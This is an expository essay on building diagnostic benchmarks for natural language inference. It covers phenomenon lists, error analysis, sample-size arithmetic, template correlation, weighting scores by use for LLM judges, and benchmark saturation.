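Asking people to fool a model helps because they can invent new kinds of items. But what they write depends on the model and the source text, as the tags for Adversarial NLI showed. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out that keeping only the items a model fails can remove phenomena it already handles from the dataset. A later model could then lose one of those skills without anybody noticing. It could even score higher by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test would omit the items it now gets wrong.

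The solution is a list of kinds of inference that does not depend on any model's errors, but Bowman and Dahl warn that experts tend to write items about the phenomena they study. FraCaS, for example, has 80 problems on quantifiers and no section on negation. Taxonomies from outside language technology might help, although Bowman and Dahl doubt that suitable ones exist for most tasks.

A list also does not show which phenomena deserve the most items. That depends on how common each phenomenon is and how often models get it wrong. Suppose one phenomenon appears in 20% of an application's texts and a model mishandles it 5% of the time, while another appears in 1% of the texts and the model mishandles it 40% of the time. The common one causes ten errors per thousand texts, and the rare one causes four.

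A designer therefore needs both a list and an analysis of errors, and can alternate between them:

1. Compile a list from linguistics and earlier tagging studies, including rare phenomena.
2. Write a few items for every phenomenon and every label it can produce.
3. Test several models and read their mistakes. Tag any mistake that the list does not explain as "other", a category that Sammons and colleagues also recommended.
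4. Add new categories where the "other" items have something in common, and write more items for the phenomena that cause the most errors in use. Keep some items for phenomena that models already handle.

### How many items does each phenomenon need?

If a model gets six out of eight items on a phenomenon right, it scores 75%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 41% to 93% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Eight items are therefore too few to tell whether the model is right less than half the time or almost always.

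To measure an accuracy of p to within a margin m at the same level of confidence, a designer needs about this many items:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 items per phenomenon. A list of 40 phenomena would need about 15,000 items. Those phenomena form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and testing every pair with the same margin would take about 300,000 items.

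| Margin at 90% accuracy | Items per phenomenon | For 40 phenomena | For 780 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 384 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 points | 138 | 5,500 | 108,000 |
| 10 points | 35 | 1,400 | 27,000 |

Scoring each of the three labels with the same precision would take three times as many items. By the same formula, the 30 downward monotone items in GLUE's diagnostic set give a margin of error of about 11 points.

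Complete failure is much easier to establish. The RTE system that got all ten numerical pairs wrong almost certainly had an accuracy below 30% on such pairs. Comparing two excellent models is harder. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%. That seems too high, because scores vary less near 100%. Allowing for this reduces the figure to about 12 times as much data, which is still a large increase.

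### Testing with fewer items

Testing in two stages is the easiest way to reduce the number of items needed. The first stage uses 35 items for each of 40 phenomena, or 1,400 in all. If ten phenomena then have low scores or seem especially important, 384 new items for each bring the total to 5,240, about a third of the 15,360 needed to test all 40 with 384 items each. The second stage needs new items because some phenomena will have scored badly in the first stage only by chance.

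One item can also count towards several phenomena. With an average of 2.5 tags per item, about 6,000 items could provide the 15,000 observations. The set would still need some single-step items to show which phenomenon caused a mistake.

Testing only the fifty most common combinations to within five points, instead of all 780 pairs, would take 6,900 items.

Templates are cheap but save less than they seem to, because a model that gets one sentence from a template right will often get the others right too. If N items come from templates with m items each, and ρ is the correlation between a model's answers within a template, they are worth about this many independent items:

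N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

LoNLI has 363,000 examples, an average of 1,000 per template. If the correlation between examples from the same template were 0.5, the full dataset would provide as much information as about 725 independent items, or 43 for each capability. Writing more templates would therefore improve precision much more than filling the existing ones with more names.

### Weighting by use

The right weights for combining scores on different phenomena depend on what the model is for. People now often use language models to judge whether an answer supports a claim, which is close to NLI with the answer as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

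Sathyanathan and colleagues used such a judge in their study of false assumptions in users' questions. It labelled each chatbot response as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93 out of 1 when measured against the majority vote of three people on 397 responses.

That is good overall, but it does not show which responses the judge misread. Reasoning improved GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by only 2.4 points, and the reasoning models generally gave fewer neutral answers. If the judge misread cautious wording, its mistakes could have created or hidden a difference of that size. Tagging answers that hedge, or that report a statement without endorsing it, would help to check this.

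A test for such judges should give more weight to what their work requires. Suppose that hedged or reported statements affect 30% of their decisions and arithmetic affects 5%, and that two judges score as follows:

| | Hedged or reported statements | Arithmetic | Plain average | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 98% | 89% | 83% |
| Judge B | 95% | 75% | 85% | 92% |

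Judge A has the better unweighted average, but judge B would make fewer mistakes. Someone choosing a model to check invoices might still reasonably prefer judge A. Users therefore need to set their own weights, ideally from a tagged sample of the texts they work with.

### When a test wears out

A fixed test becomes less useful once the best models all get nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this in 60 language benchmarks with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the estimated standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the test cannot separate the top five models.

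The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but that count depends heavily on how the error was estimated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items in their estimate to stop very large tests from dominating the results. With this method, top scores of 95% and 93% on a test with 10,000 items give an index of 0.70, although a two-point gap on that many items would normally be clear evidence of a difference. When they used the full number of items instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although the ranking changed little.

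Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping test items private made no clear difference, although only four benchmarks did so.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, reporting results for subgroups of items and deciding in advance when to retire a test. Tagging each item with the phenomena it tests makes all of this easier. If every good model handles passives, a designer can keep a few passive items as a safeguard and spend the budget on phenomena where models still differ.

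Nie and colleagues proposed a more radical solution for Adversarial NLI, which was to keep adding rounds indefinitely and make the test "a moving target". But each round's test items are ones that the model in that round labelled incorrectly, so a lower score in a later round may only mean that the items are harder. A refreshed test could instead replace the sentences but keep the same number of items for each phenomenon and label. Running the same models on the old and new versions would show how much the difficulty had changed.
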